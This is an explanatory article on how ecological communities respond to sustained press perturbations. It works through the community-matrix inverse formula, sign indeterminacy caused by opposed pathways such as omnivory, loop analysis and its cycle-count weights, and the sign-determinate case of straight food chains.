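# Indeterminacy of community responses to press perturbations in food-web models

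## What is a press perturbation, and how is its outcome calculated?

A press perturbation is a sustained change to the growth rate or density of one species in an ecological community, which continues until the community settles at a new equilibrium. For example, a fishery can press a fish species downward by taking the same tonnage every year, and a hatchery can press it upward by releasing young fish every spring. Other species usually change too, because the pressed species' predators have more or less to eat and its prey suffer more or less predation. These changes then spread through the food web, the network of who eats whom.

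Ecologists use a short formula to predict how a press perturbation will change the abundance of every species in a food web. Its input is a table of how strongly each species affects each of the others, and field workers seldom know those strengths well. In a web of more than a few species, the predicted response of a given species can change from an increase to a decrease within the range of that uncertainty, a problem known as sign indeterminacy. The formula also applies beyond fisheries and ecology. *PressPurt* (Koslicki, Gibbon and Novak, 2022), which describes software that applies the formula, lists gene knock-downs and courses of antibiotics alongside fisheries harvest as examples of presses.

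### Press and pulse

The terms "press" and "pulse" perturbation come from *Perturbation experiments in community ecology* (Bender, Case and Gilpin, 1984). A pulse is a one-off change in abundance, such as tipping one bucket of extra snails into a tide pool, after which the experimenter leaves the community to recover. In a press, the experimenter sustains the change, for example by adding a bucket of snails every week or topping them up to hold them at a chosen density.

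Pulse and press experiments measure different effects. Just after a pulse, only the snails' numbers have changed, so any early shift in another species' growth rate is a response to the snails. Indirect effects, which pass through other species, take time to build up. For example, the algae must decline before other species that eat them run short of food. An experimenter who measures growth rates quickly enough therefore captures only the direct effects, those of one species on another without an intermediary. In a press experiment, researchers wait for the community to settle. By then, every route between the species has had time to act, so the final abundances reflect both direct and indirect effects, even if the researchers are interested in only one pair of species. Berlow, Neutel and colleagues (2004) point out in *Interaction strengths in food webs* that the outcome of a small press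 is always a response of the whole system.

### From direct effects to the eventual change

The abundance of species i is Nᵢ, and its population growth rate is fᵢ(N), the number of individuals (or the biomass) the species gains per unit of time. This rate can depend on the abundance of every species present. At an equilibrium, all the growth rates are zero. The equilibrium is stable if the community returns to it after a small disturbance.

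The community matrix A holds the slopes of these growth rates at a stable equilibrium:

Aᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂Nⱼ

Entry (i, j) is the change in the growth rate of species i when species j becomes slightly more abundant and the abundances of all other species stay the same. These entries, called interaction strengths, cover only direct effects. The diagonal entries describe self-regulation, a species' effect on its own growth rate, which is usually negative because crowded animals compete with each other.

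Koslicki and colleagues write a press as a constant term added to the growth equation:

dNᵢ/dt = fᵢ(N) + uᵢ

Here uᵢ is a steady rate of input to species i, or of removal if it is negative. The community comes to rest where growth and input cancel, that is, where fᵢ(N) + uᵢ = 0 for every species. The abundances that satisfy these equations depend on the input, so one can ask how they shift as the input to one species, j, increases slightly. Differentiating each equation with respect to uⱼ gives

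Σₖ Aᵢₖ (dNₖ/duⱼ) = −1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise.

In matrix form this is A (dN/du) = −I, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of A leaves

dN/du = −A⁻¹

Entry (i, j) of the net-effects matrix is the eventual change in species i per unit of sustained input to species j. The calculation finds the one combination of species changes whose direct effects, summed for each species' growth rate, exactly offset the input.

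*How to predict community responses to perturbations* (Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues, 2013) derives the same result from the implicit function theorem. The paper explains that solving for the new equilibrium becomes prohibitively difficult beyond about three species, whereas the formula needs only the slopes at the old equilibrium. The formula also handles a disturbance that directly affects several species at once, such as a mild drought. The combined response is the sum of those species' columns in the net-effects matrix, each weighted by the direct impact on that species.

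Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, note that the determinant of −A is positive at a stable equilibrium. The inverse of −A therefore exists, and dividing by the determinant, the last step in computing it, cannot change the sign of any response. Each sign depends only on the numerator, which is a sum of products of interaction strengths.

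A press is equivalent to a continuous series of tiny pulses. In a stable community, the effects of each pulse die away, and adding up the effects of a unit pulse over all time gives −A⁻¹.

### A predator and its prey

The smallest interesting food web has one prey species and one predator. Suppose the community matrix is as follows.

| | Effect of prey | Effect of predator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On prey growth | −1 | −0.5 |
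| On predator growth | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Now press the prey upward by one unit of input per unit of time. If x is the eventual change in prey and y the eventual change in predators, the two growth rates balance when

−1x − 0.5y + 1 = 0

0.4x − 0.1y = 0

The second equation gives y = 4x. Substituting this into the first gives 3x = 1, so prey rise by 0.33 and predators by 1.33. If the predators could not respond, prey would rise by 1 unit, so the increase in predators reduces the prey's gain by two thirds. A pulse, by contrast, adds one unit of prey only once. Prey then initially decline at a rate of 1 and predators grow at a rate of 0.4, as given by the first column of A.

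Would other numbers give another direction? Call the four strengths −a, −b, c and −d, in the order of the table, with a, b and c positive and d positive or zero. Then the responses to a press on the prey are

prey: d / (ad + bc)

predator: c / (ad + bc)

No term in either expression can be negative, so stocking the prey never reduces the prey and always increases the predator, whatever the strengths, as long as they have these signs. The signs of the responses to a press on the predator are also fixed. The prey change by −b/(ad + bc), here −1.67, and the predators by a/(ad + bc), here 3.33. With more than two species, these signs are no longer guaranteed. In *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs*, Montoya, Woodward and colleagues (2009) studied nine unusually well-measured food webs and calculated that the predator's net effect on its prey was positive for 40% of the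 predator–prey links.

Even when the direction of the response is settled, its size depends on the parameter values. The numerator of the prey's own response is d, the predator's self-regulation. If d were 1 instead of 0.1, the prey would increase by 0.83 per unit of input. If d were zero, the prey would not increase at all, and the predators would increase by 1/b, or 2 units. This is because predators without self-regulation stop growing at only one prey density, where the gains from feeding just offset deaths. Any surplus of prey produces more predators until the surplus is gone. Stocking such a lake with roach would therefore increase the number of pike but not the number of roach.

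Aufderheide and colleagues find the same zero response in a more general predator–prey model, in which a second predator arrives and reduces the prey. If the resident predators die at a constant rate per head and do not interfere with each other's feeding, prey abundance ends up unchanged and the resident predators decline. The outcome depends heavily on self-regulation, which is a problem because self-regulation is one of the harder quantities to observe. Montoya and colleagues had no direct measurements of it for their food webs and assumed that it was proportional to each species' natural death rate.

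Bender, Case and Gilpin also had in mind presses that hold a species at a fixed density. If the prey are held one unit above their old level, the predators settle where 0.4 − 0.1y = 0, which is a rise of 4. The steady input changed the two species in the same ratio (1.33 to 0.33). Liang (2026), in *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics*, proves for a standard class of models that any change confined to one species' growth equation shifts all the species in fixed proportions. The two designs therefore agree on the direction of every other species' response, provided that the pressed species increases when its input increases. With d at zero, the density experiment has no equilibrium, because the predators would keep multiplying for as long as the prey were held at the higher density.

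The inverse combines the effects along every route from one species to another. *Measures of net effects in signed social and ecological networks* (Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas, 2025) defines net effects as the product of the direct effects along each route, summed over routes of every length. Adding the routes one by one can fail to converge, as it does for this pair. Each extra unit of prey supports 4 extra predators (0.4 divided by 0.1), and each of those lowers the prey by 0.5, so every trip around the loop multiplies the change in prey by −2. The running total goes 1, −1, 3, −5 and keeps growing in size while alternating in sign. The paper gives the condition for the sum to converge, which is roughly that the interactions be weak enough, and rescales the strengths where it fails. The inverse needs no such condition because it solves both balances at once.

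### One name for several matrices

Ecologists have used the term "community matrix" for at least three different objects: the Interaction matrix, the Alpha matrix and the Jacobian matrix. *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations* (Novak, Yeakel and colleagues, 2016), a review written largely to sort this out, distinguishes the three and relates them to three further variants. The term "interaction strength" is even more ambiguous; Berlow and colleagues count eleven different quantities that go by that name.

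The community matrix A defined above is the Jacobian, whose entries are the slopes of whole-population growth rates. It is most easily confused with the matrix of per-capita effects.

| Matrix | What entry (i, j) measures | Units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-capita interaction matrix | effect of one more j on the growth rate per head of i | 1 / (abundance × time) |
| Community matrix (Jacobian) | effect of one more j on the growth rate of the whole population of i | 1 / time |
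| Net-effects matrix | eventual change in i per unit of sustained input to j | time |

In the generalized Lotka–Volterra model, the standard model of interacting populations, per-capita growth is a constant intrinsic growth rate plus a weighted sum of the abundances. Each entry of the community matrix is the corresponding entry of the per-capita matrix multiplied by the equilibrium abundance of the affected species. Notation varies. Katayama and Ito (2026), in *Linear response in generalized Lotka-Volterra systems with a finite number of species*, use A for the per-capita matrix and M for the Jacobian, while Liang uses A and C.

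Suppose the example community has 10 units of prey and 2 of predators. Dividing each row of the table by the abundance of the affected species gives per-capita effects of −0.1 and −0.05 on the prey, and of 0.2 and −0.05 on the predator. Because abundances are positive, the division never changes the signs, but it can change which effects are larger. In the community matrix, the predator's effect on the prey (0.5) is larger than the prey's effect on the predator (0.4), but per capita it is only a quarter as large. Calling an interaction "strong" therefore means little unless the reader knows which matrix is meant.

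The form of the press similarly affects the outcome. At a prey abundance of 10, raising the prey's per-capita growth rate by 0.01 is equivalent to an input of 0.1, which raises prey abundance by about 0.033 and predator abundance by about 0.133.

### When the formula holds

The derivation assumes that the community starts at a stable equilibrium, that the press is small, and that no species disappears. The press must be small because the calculation uses slopes at the equilibrium, which describe the response only near that point. Aufderheide and colleagues warn that the result is valid only to linear order.

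Liang points out that in Lotka–Volterra communities, the predicted shift is exact for a change of any size in a species' intrinsic growth rate, as long as every species survives. If feeding saturates when prey are plentiful, as it does for most real predators, the shift is no longer proportional to the change in growth rate. Liang tested this in one five-species community, where the response deviated from a straight line by 1 to 7%.

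The survival condition can fail under a small press. If the example community follows Lotka–Volterra dynamics, its abundances imply an intrinsic growth rate of 1.1 for the prey. When harvesting adds an extra death rate m to the prey, prey settle at 10 − 3.33m and predators at 2 − 13.33m. The predators disappear at m = 0.15, when the prey have fallen only from 10 to 9.5. A harvest rate equal to 14% of the prey's intrinsic growth rate therefore reduces the prey by 5% and eliminates the predators, even though they are not harvested. Beyond that point, the prey decline by 10 units instead of 3.33 for each unit of m, because there are no longer any predators whose decline could partly offset the harvest.

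Kinks of this kind were common in Liang's simulations, which varied a single interaction coefficient over a very wide range in random communities of five or eight species. In 92% of the 93 runs with a suitable equilibrium throughout, at least one species vanished or came back as the coefficient changed. Berlow and colleagues note that a large entry in the community matrix, which describes the effect of a very small change, need not mean a large effect when an experiment removes a species altogether.

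The equilibrium assumption is the hardest to reconcile with nature, where populations fluctuate from season to season and some cycle indefinitely. Liang partly addresses this problem by showing that in Lotka–Volterra models that cycle or behave chaotically, long-term average abundances obey the same relations as equilibrium abundances, provided no species dies out.

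## Why can a response go either way when the sign of every interaction is known?

With one prey and one predator, the signs of the interactions determine the direction of every response, but adding a third species can make the direction uncertain. One example is a food web with a resource such as algae, a consumer that eats it, and a predator that eats both. Ecologists call this omnivory, because the predator feeds at more than one level of the food chain, or intraguild predation, because the predator also competes with its prey for food.

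Suppose a manager adds some of the resource every week. This gives the consumer more to eat, which tends to increase its numbers. It also gives the predator more to eat, and more predators kill more consumers, which tends to reduce the consumer's numbers. The signs of the links in this web therefore don't determine whether the consumer increases or decreases.

### An omnivore, its prey and their shared food

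The community matrix below is an illustration. Its numbers do not come from a real food web.

| | Effect of resource | Effect of consumer | Effect of predator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On resource growth | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| On consumer growth | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| On predator growth | e | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The direction of the consumer's response depends on four of the nine entries. Their sizes, all positive, are c for the consumer's gain from the resource (0.4), d for the predator's direct harm to the consumer (0.5), m for the predator's self-regulation (0.2), and e for the predator's gain from the resource. The table does not specify the value of e.

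To find the response, reverse every sign in the matrix, which gives −A. Then cross out the row of the pressed species (the resource) and the column of the responding species (the consumer). This leaves −c and d in the upper row and −e and m in the lower row, and the determinant of these four entries is de − cm. The cofactor is this determinant with a sign that depends on the position in the matrix, here a minus. Dividing the cofactor by the determinant of the whole of −A gives the response:

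change in consumer = (cm − de) / det(−A)

Since det(−A) is positive in any stable community, the consumer increases if cm is larger than de and decreases if cm is smaller. Here cm represents the direct path, where extra resource feeds the consumer, and de represents the path through the predator, where extra resource feeds predators that eat consumers.

Dividing both terms by m shows that the consumer gains if c is larger than d × (e/m). The ratio e/m is the number of extra predators that one extra unit of resource would support if the consumer stayed constant. With e = 0.1, that is half a predator, which lowers the consumer's growth by 0.25, while the extra food raises it by 0.4. With e = 0.2, it is one predator, which lowers growth by 0.5, more than the food raises it.

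| | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cm | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| de | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| det(−A) | 0.265 | 0.22 |
| Change in resource | +0.64 | +0.77 |
| Change in consumer | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Change in predator | +0.49 | +0.64 |

Both versions of the web are stable. They differ only in the strength of the weakest link between two species, and doubling it reverses the consumer's response, which changes sign at e = 0.16. Even at e = 0.1, the consumer increases only because the extra resource adds slightly more to its growth rate (0.257) than the extra predators subtract (0.245).

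If the predator does not regulate its own numbers, m is zero and the term cm vanishes. Feeding the resource then always reduces the consumer, as long as the three species coexist stably. Diehl and Feißel (2000) reached the same conclusion in *Effects of Enrichment on Three‐Level Food Chains with Omnivory*, using a general model in which enrichment always raised the resource and lowered the consumer. Their laboratory cultures, with mixed bacteria as the resource, gave suggestive support but were not a strict test.

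Classical theory even predicts that the consumer dies out in very productive environments. Namba, Takeuchi and Banerjee (2025) note that field studies challenge this prediction, and that other theorists have tried to explain the discrepancy by the resource's low nutritional quality. If the resource is poor food for the predator in particular, e is small, which favours the consumer. Self-regulation in the predator would also favour the consumer, so the prediction depends on an assumption about m.

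### Every response is a sum over paths

The same reading works for a web of any size. A path from one species to another follows the links between them and visits no species twice. The response of species i to a press on species j is

(sum over all paths from j to i of: product of the strengths along the path × feedback of the species off the path) / det(−A)

The feedback of the species off the path is the determinant of −A restricted to those species. For a single species, this feedback is the species' self-regulation, which is why m multiplies c in the example. If the path includes every species, as the path through the predator does, this factor is 1. The sign of a response is certain only if all the terms in the sum have the same sign.

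In a straight food chain, the signs of the interactions determine the sign of every response. Only one path leads from any species to any other, and the species off the path always contribute a factor that is positive or zero. When the two direct effects between predator and resource are added, three of the nine responses in the web contain opposed terms. These are the consumer's response to a press on the resource, the predator's response to a press on the consumer, and the resource's response to a press on the predator. The predator's response has opposed terms because consumers are food for the predator but also eat its other food. The resource's response is 1.70 at e = 0.1, so adding predators increases the resource even though they eat it, because they remove consumers that would have eaten far more of it. This makes Montoya and colleagues' finding that many predators have a positive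 net effect on their prey less surprising.

Omnivory is only one source of opposed paths. Higashi and Nakajima (1995), in *Indirect Effects in Ecological Interaction Networks*, give the example of three competitors. Species 1 harms species 3 directly, but it also harms species 2, which competes with species 3. If competition between species 2 and 3 is strong enough, an increase in species 1 benefits species 3, even though every interaction between species is negative.

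Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, write out the terms for a plankton model with five variables. A press on variable 4 reaches variable 2 along three paths. Variable 4 benefits variable 2 directly, and it also benefits variable 3, which benefits variable 5, which benefits variable 2. These two paths contribute positive terms. The third contributes a negative term, because variable 4 directly harms variable 5, which benefits variable 2. Variable 2 therefore increases only if the harm from 4 to 5 stays below a limit set by six other interaction strengths. A biologist who knows the organisms may be able to judge whether it does. Dambacher and colleagues point out that in larger webs such a condition can contain hundreds of terms.

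The species off a path can also create opposed terms. If two of them compete, their joint feedback is the product of their self-regulation minus the product of their effects on each other. When the second product is larger, the joint feedback is negative and reverses the sign of the path's contribution. For this reason, even a species' response to a press on itself can contain opposed terms. In the plankton model, variable 1's response to its own press has six positive terms and one negative.

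Part of the matrix has no influence on the direction of a given response. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2002), in *Relevance of community structure in assessing indeterminacy of ecological predictions*, explain that crossing out a row and a column removes all links into the pressed species and all links out of the responding species. In the omnivory example, this removes five of the nine entries. How heavily the consumer grazes the resource affects the size of the consumer's response, through the determinant, but not its direction. A field worker who wanted only the direction would not need to measure this grazing, provided that the community is stable.

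### Paths of increasing length

Higashi and Nakajima reach the same net effects by following a disturbance outward, one link at a time. They first rescale the direct effects:

dᵢⱼ = −aᵢⱼ / aᵢᵢ

This is how far species i would eventually shift for a unit change in species j if all other species stayed constant. With D as the matrix of these values (and zeros on its diagonal), and R as the diagonal matrix with entries −1/aⱼⱼ, the expansion is

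−A⁻¹ = (I + D + D² + D³ + …) R

The term with D contains the direct effects, the term with D² contains all two-step routes, and so on. Unlike the paths in the previous formula, these routes can pass through the same species more than once, so the series never ends. Each route again contributes the product of its links, but here the links are rescaled and their product is multiplied by the factor for the pressed species in R.

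In the omnivory example, the direct route from resource to consumer contributes +4. The two-step route through the predator contributes −2.5 if e = 0.1 and −5 if e = 0.2, so the total after two steps is +1.5 or −1. These totals have the same signs as the final responses, but adding the three-step routes ends this agreement. At e = 0.1, three-step routes contribute −47, four-step routes +27, and five-step routes more than +550. The series diverges, as it did for the predator and prey in the previous section. The cofactor formula avoids this problem because it contains a finite number of paths and accounts for all return trips in its other factors.

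Another expansion by Higashi and Nakajima sorts the effects by age instead of by number of links:

−A⁻¹ = I + (I + A) + (I + A)² + …

Here each power adds the effects of input that arrived one time step earlier. The series does converge in the example, but its running total changes sign along the way. For e = 0.1, effects on the consumer up to two steps old add up to +0.71, those up to seven steps old add up to −0.17, and the complete sum is +0.11. For e = 0.2, the total is +0.66 after two steps and ends at −0.09. An observer who stopped early would see the consumer increase in both webs, because the consumer benefits from extra food before the predators have multiplied.

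If an effect that enters a loop comes back multiplied by c (not the consumer's gain above), repeated trips multiply it by 1 + c + c² + …, or 1/(1 − c). As long as c is below 1, the loop changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Higashi and Nakajima apply this to pest control. Killing pests at a steady rate leaves more of the crop for the surviving pests, which partly offsets the killing. If this loop returns half the effect with the opposite sign, the pest's eventual decline is two thirds of what it would otherwise be. A predator of the pest adds a similar loop, because predators decline when pests do. If that loop is equally strong, the decline is only half of what it would be without either loop. A competitor of the pest increases the decline, because it multiplies when pests become scarce and then holds them down. Replacing the predator with a competitor whose loop is equally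 strong restores the full decline.

Responses in large webs are hard to predict because effects can travel along so many routes. If every species affects four others, there are 4 one-step routes out of a species, 16 two-step routes and 1,024 five-step routes. Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, note that the number of possible indirect pathways grows geometrically with the size of the network. The number of paths without repeated species can grow even faster. If every species affects every other, a new species can be inserted at any point in any existing path, so the number of paths between two given species is 2 in a web of three, 5 in a web of four, 16 in a web of five and 109,601 in a web of ten. Real food webs have far fewer links than that. The five-variable plankton model has between two and eight terms per response,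 while a completely connected model would have 24.

The more terms a response has, the more chances they have to differ in sign. If coin tosses set the signs, ten terms would all agree in only one case out of 512. Signs in a food web are less random than that. Dambacher and colleagues measure how ambiguous a response is by counting its positive and negative terms, but this treats all terms as equally large, and one strong path can outweigh many weak ones.

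### Opposed terms and unknown sizes

A response is indeterminate when its terms have opposite signs and nobody knows their sizes well enough to tell whether the positive or negative terms are larger in total. Both conditions are necessary. The two-species web has no opposing terms, so the sign of the response does not depend on their sizes. Terms do oppose each other in the omnivory web, but anyone who knows their exact sizes can compute the response.

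*Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* (2011) likewise treats inaccurate measurements of interaction strength and indeterminacy from indirect effects as separate limitations. In *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, Dambacher and colleagues make a related distinction between adding terms, which depends on the structure of the web, and multiplying interaction strengths within each term. The structure determines which terms exist and their signs. More accurate measurement cannot remove an opposing term, though it may show that the term is too small to matter.

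The closer the opposed terms are in size, the more accurate the measurements must be. When each strength lies within a known interval, Giordano and Altafini calculate the response at every combination of lowest and highest values. If its sign is the same at all of these combinations, it is the same everywhere between them. In the omnivory example, this means 16 combinations of c, d, e and m. With e = 0.1, the consumer certainly increases if each of the four estimates is within 11% of the true value, but errors of 12% can reverse the answer. With e = 0.2, the limit lies between 5% and 6%. If e were only 0.01, the prediction would hold despite errors of almost 60%, even though the web would have the same signs and the same two paths. The determinant does not affect these limits while the community remains stable, but a determinant near zero, which goes with an eigenvalue near zero, magnifies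 every response and any error in it.

The check becomes expensive in large webs because each uncertain strength doubles the number of corners. Thirty uncertain strengths already give about a billion.

Iles and Novak point out that interaction strengths vary substantially in nature as well as being estimated with error, so better measurement would not remove all of this uncertainty. If predators gain 0.1 from the resource in one lake and 0.2 in the next, feeding the resource will increase the consumer in the first lake and reduce it in the second. A precise estimate of the average, 0.15, would predict a small increase in both.

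## What can be predicted from the signs of interactions alone?

Loop analysis predicts the direction of responses from the signs of the interactions alone. The ecologist Richard Levins published the method in 1974 and 1975 for communities in which biologists know who eats whom but have not measured how strongly the species interact. It gives a definite direction when all the terms in the formula for a response have the same sign, and otherwise shows which interaction strengths the direction depends on. Later work added a rule for guessing the direction by counting the positive and negative terms.

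According to Justus (2006), in *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling*, Levins thought too many biologists were imitating the precise but highly idealised models of physics. He also criticised the very detailed ecosystem models of the International Biological Program, a large research effort of the 1960s. Collecting the data they needed was not feasible, and he doubted that they would make ecosystems easier to understand. *On the History of Ecosystem Dynamical Modeling* (Cosme, Thomas and Gaucherel, 2023) explains that these models gained precision and realism at the cost of generality, and that Levins offered loop analysis mainly as a complement to them. Loop analysis is more general because a result that follows from signs alone applies to every community whose interactions have those signs.

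The method can also include things that are hard to measure. Dambacher and colleagues mention models of Italian wetlands that combine environmental quality with tourism and recreation. They also cite an assessment of a zooplankton species introduced to a deep lake, in which the modellers knew only the simple feeding relations.

Economists had already worked on the same problem, which they called comparative statics, the study of how an economic equilibrium shifts when a condition such as a tax changes. They are often confident about the direction in which one part of an economy affects another, but doubt that anyone can determine the exact relationship. In 1962, Kelvin Lancaster found conditions under which the signs alone determine the outcome, and other economists completed the list in 1968. Justus considers these conditions too complicated to give much insight into what a predictable system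 looks like. Cosme and colleagues trace the method's origins to the economics of the 1920s, while Justus traces them to path analysis, a statistical technique that Sewall Wright introduced in 1921. Justus also notes that an electrical engineer found the same link between matrices and graphs in 1953.

### From a signed graph to a response

Levins starts from a signed graph, in which each species is a point, each positive effect is an arrow, and each negative effect is a line ending in a small circle. Self-regulation appears as a negative link from a species to itself. The following steps give the response of species i to a press on species j.

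1. Find every path from j to i that visits no species twice. If i and j are the same species, the path is just that species, and its sign is positive.
2. For each path, list the species that are not on it. They form the complementary subsystem.
3. Find every way of dividing the complementary subsystem into loops, so that each species belongs to exactly one loop. A loop is a path that returns to its starting point, and self-regulation is a loop of length one.
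4. Multiply the signs of the links on the path, then reverse the result once for every positive loop. A loop is positive if it has an even number of negative links, as with two competitors that harm each other. It is negative if the number is odd, as with self-regulation or a predator and its prey.
5. Add up the results.

Dambacher and colleagues call each combination of a path and a set of loops a feedback cycle. Each cycle is one term of the sum in the previous section. In the omnivory web, the consumer's response to a press on the resource has one positive and one negative cycle, so the signs give no reason to expect an increase rather than a decrease.

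Levins expressed the loops in terms of feedback. For a group of k species, he defined

Fₖ = Σₘ (−1)ᵐ⁺¹ L(m, k)

where L(m, k) adds up the products of interaction strengths over all sets of m separate loops that together include all k species. This equals the determinant of −A for those species with a minus sign in front, so a group that dampens its own changes has negative feedback. Dividing by the feedback of the whole community cancels the minus sign, so Levins's formula for the response is the same as the one in the previous section.

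He also used feedback to test for stability. A stable community needs negative feedback at every level k, and the feedback at lower levels must be strong enough relative to that at higher levels. Signs alone often can't show whether a community passes this test either. Justus gives an example in which species 1 regulates itself and benefits species 2, which benefits species 3, while both 2 and 3 harm species 1. This community is stable only if the strength of 1's self-regulation multiplied by 2's harm to 1 is greater than 3's gain from 2 multiplied by 3's harm to 1. Predictions about presses therefore usually rest on the assumption that the community is stable.

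### Counting cycles in a plankton community

Tracing paths by eye becomes unmanageable in webs of more than about five species. In 2002, Dambacher and colleagues replaced the drawings with matrix calculations and published computer programs for them. In 2003 they demonstrated the calculations on Lewi Stone's 1990 plankton model, the five-variable model from the previous section. The model's interactions have the following signs.

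| | Effect of 1 | Effect of 2 | Effect of 3 | Effect of 4 | Effect of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On 1 | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On 2 | − | − | 0 | + | + |
| On 3 | 0 | 0 | − | + | 0 |
| On 4 | 0 | 0 | − | − | + |
| On 5 | + | − | + | − | − |

As described earlier, a press on variable 4 reaches variable 2 along two positive paths and one negative path. The variables off each path form no loops except their own self-regulation, so each path gives exactly one cycle. The weighted prediction is the net number of cycles divided by the total number, which is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

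The matrix method computes these counts for all responses at once. It replaces every interaction strength with +1, −1 or 0 and takes the adjoint of −A, which is the inverse of −A multiplied by its determinant. Each entry of the adjoint is the net number of cycles in one response. The totals come from the permanent, which is calculated like a determinant but without any subtraction. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. To obtain the total for one response, one ignores all the minus signs in the matrix, crosses out the row of the pressed species and the column of the responding species, and takes the permanent of the rest. These totals make up the absolute-feedback matrix T, and the weights are

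Wᵢⱼ = |adjoint(−A)ᵢⱼ| / Tᵢⱼ

A response without any cycles is certain to be zero, so by convention it has a weight of 1. An example is the response of roach to stocking when pike do not regulate their own numbers.

In the plankton model, the net and total counts are as follows.

| | Press on 1 | Press on 2 | Press on 3 | Press on 4 | Press on 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response of 1 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
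| Response of 2 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Response of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Response of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Response of 5 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The signs of eight of the 25 responses are certain. An upward press on variable 5 increases all five variables whatever the interaction strengths, and an upward press on variable 1 increases variables 3, 4 and 5. Five responses are evenly split between increase and decrease. The other 12 lean towards an increase, with weights between 1/7 and 5/7.

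When Dambacher and colleagues inserted Stone's own estimates of the interaction strengths, the qualitative prediction failed for all eight responses with weights below 0.5 and for no others. Five of the eight had equal numbers of positive and negative cycles, so the method predicted no change and any real change counted as an error. In the other three, most of the cycles had the wrong sign. One of these was the response of variable 2 to variable 4, where the single negative cycle outweighed the two positive ones.

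### How often is the majority right?

Dambacher and colleagues tested the weights on 18 models, half with five variables and half with ten. The models included a stream community, two Danish lakes, a New England tide pool and an old field. They built further models by adding or removing links such as omnivory, competition or mutualism. For each model, they drew 5,000 sets of interaction strengths at random between 0.01 and 1, then repeated this with all self-regulation fixed at 1. They discarded unstable communities and checked how often the calculated response had the predicted sign.

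When the weight was above 0.5, the sign was generally correct in more than 90% of cases. Below 0.5, the success rate fell steeply, reaching zero at a weight of 0. The paper therefore proposes 0.5 as a general threshold for trusting a prediction. The success rate reaches zero because a weight of 0 was scored as a prediction of no change, which can never match a simulated response. Guessing at random between increase and decrease would have been right about half the time.

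The share of responses above the threshold varied across the whole range from model to model, and some ten-variable models were about as predictable as some five-variable ones. Strong self-regulation usually improved the predictions, by up to 10%, but sometimes made them worse.

The test is easier than its range of two orders of magnitude suggests. The researchers drew interaction strengths evenly between 0.01 and 1, so about nine in ten were above 0.1. This is also why extending the range to three orders of magnitude made almost no difference. They call the even distribution pessimistic because a skewed one would have a smaller standard deviation. However, the direction of a response depends on ratios between strengths, so the spread relative to the average matters more. This relative spread would be about twice as large if the strengths were distributed evenly on a logarithmic scale, with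 values around 0.03 as common as values around 0.3.

In the limiting case, strengths vary so widely that the largest cycle always outweighs all the others together. If every cycle is equally likely to be the largest, the sign of the majority of cycles correctly predicts the response with probability (1 + W)/2. This probability is 75% at the threshold of W = 0.5, and would be two thirds for variable 2's response to variable 4. With strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and without discarding unstable communities, the probability of an increase is 78%. These odds are better than a coin toss, but a manager would need to know how variable the strengths are before relying on them.

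Counting cycles predicts the size of a response less reliably than its sign. In some simulations, responses with more net cycles were larger, but Dambacher and colleagues found that weak links and uneven interaction strengths easily destroyed this relationship. They therefore advise using the net count only as a rough guide to relative size. Even a response with a highly predictable sign may be too small to detect.

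In 2021, ecologists compared loop analysis with a more detailed simulation that tracked individual organisms and used field data on abundance. They applied both methods to food webs at six sites on the Kelian River in Borneo, from pristine rainforest to a human settlement. Each food web had 12 to 15 groups, such as carnivorous fish or algae. The ecologists reduced each group in turn and classified the effect on every other group as an increase, a decrease or no change. On average, the two methods agreed on less than half of the effects, and agreement for individual groups ranged from 7% to 64%.

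These figures are less damaging to loop analysis than they look. Most of the weights in these webs were below 0.5, so most of the predictions were unreliable by the method's own standard. The simulation was also a model, and its errors count against loop analysis when the two are compared. Still, the river results show that a web of 12 to 15 groups can have few predictions above the threshold.

### Webs with certain signs

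The best-known example is the straight food chain from the previous section. *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks* (Koslicki and Novak, 2017) proves the general result for tridiagonal matrices, whose only non-zero entries lie on the diagonal and next to it. In a food chain, this means each species directly affects only itself and its neighbours. The proof requires all self-effects to have the same sign and the two effects between each pair of neighbours to have opposite signs.

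The reason lies in the feedback of the complementary subsystem. Number the species from the bottom of the chain, and let Dₖ be the determinant of −A for the lowest k species. If sₖ is the self-regulation of species k, and gₖ is the product of the sizes of the two effects between species k and k + 1, then

Dₖ = sₖDₖ₋₁ + gₖ₋₁Dₖ₋₂

with D₀ = 1 and D₁ = s₁. This gives D₂ = s₁s₂ + g₁ and D₃ = s₁s₂s₃ + s₃g₁ + s₁g₂. However long the chain, no minus sign ever appears. A path through the chain leaves one block of species below it and another above it, and the same reasoning applies to both. The sign of the response is therefore the sign of the only path.

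In a lake with algae, zooplankton, small fish and pike, stocking pike reduces small fish, increases zooplankton and reduces algae. Adding nutrients for the algae increases all four. A response can be zero if some species lack self-regulation, but it cannot have the opposite sign. The theorem also applies to two prey species with a shared predator, which form a chain of three with the predator in the middle. An increase in one prey species feeds the predator, which then reduces the other prey. The same is true of a branching web whose links form no circuits, because only one path connects any two species.

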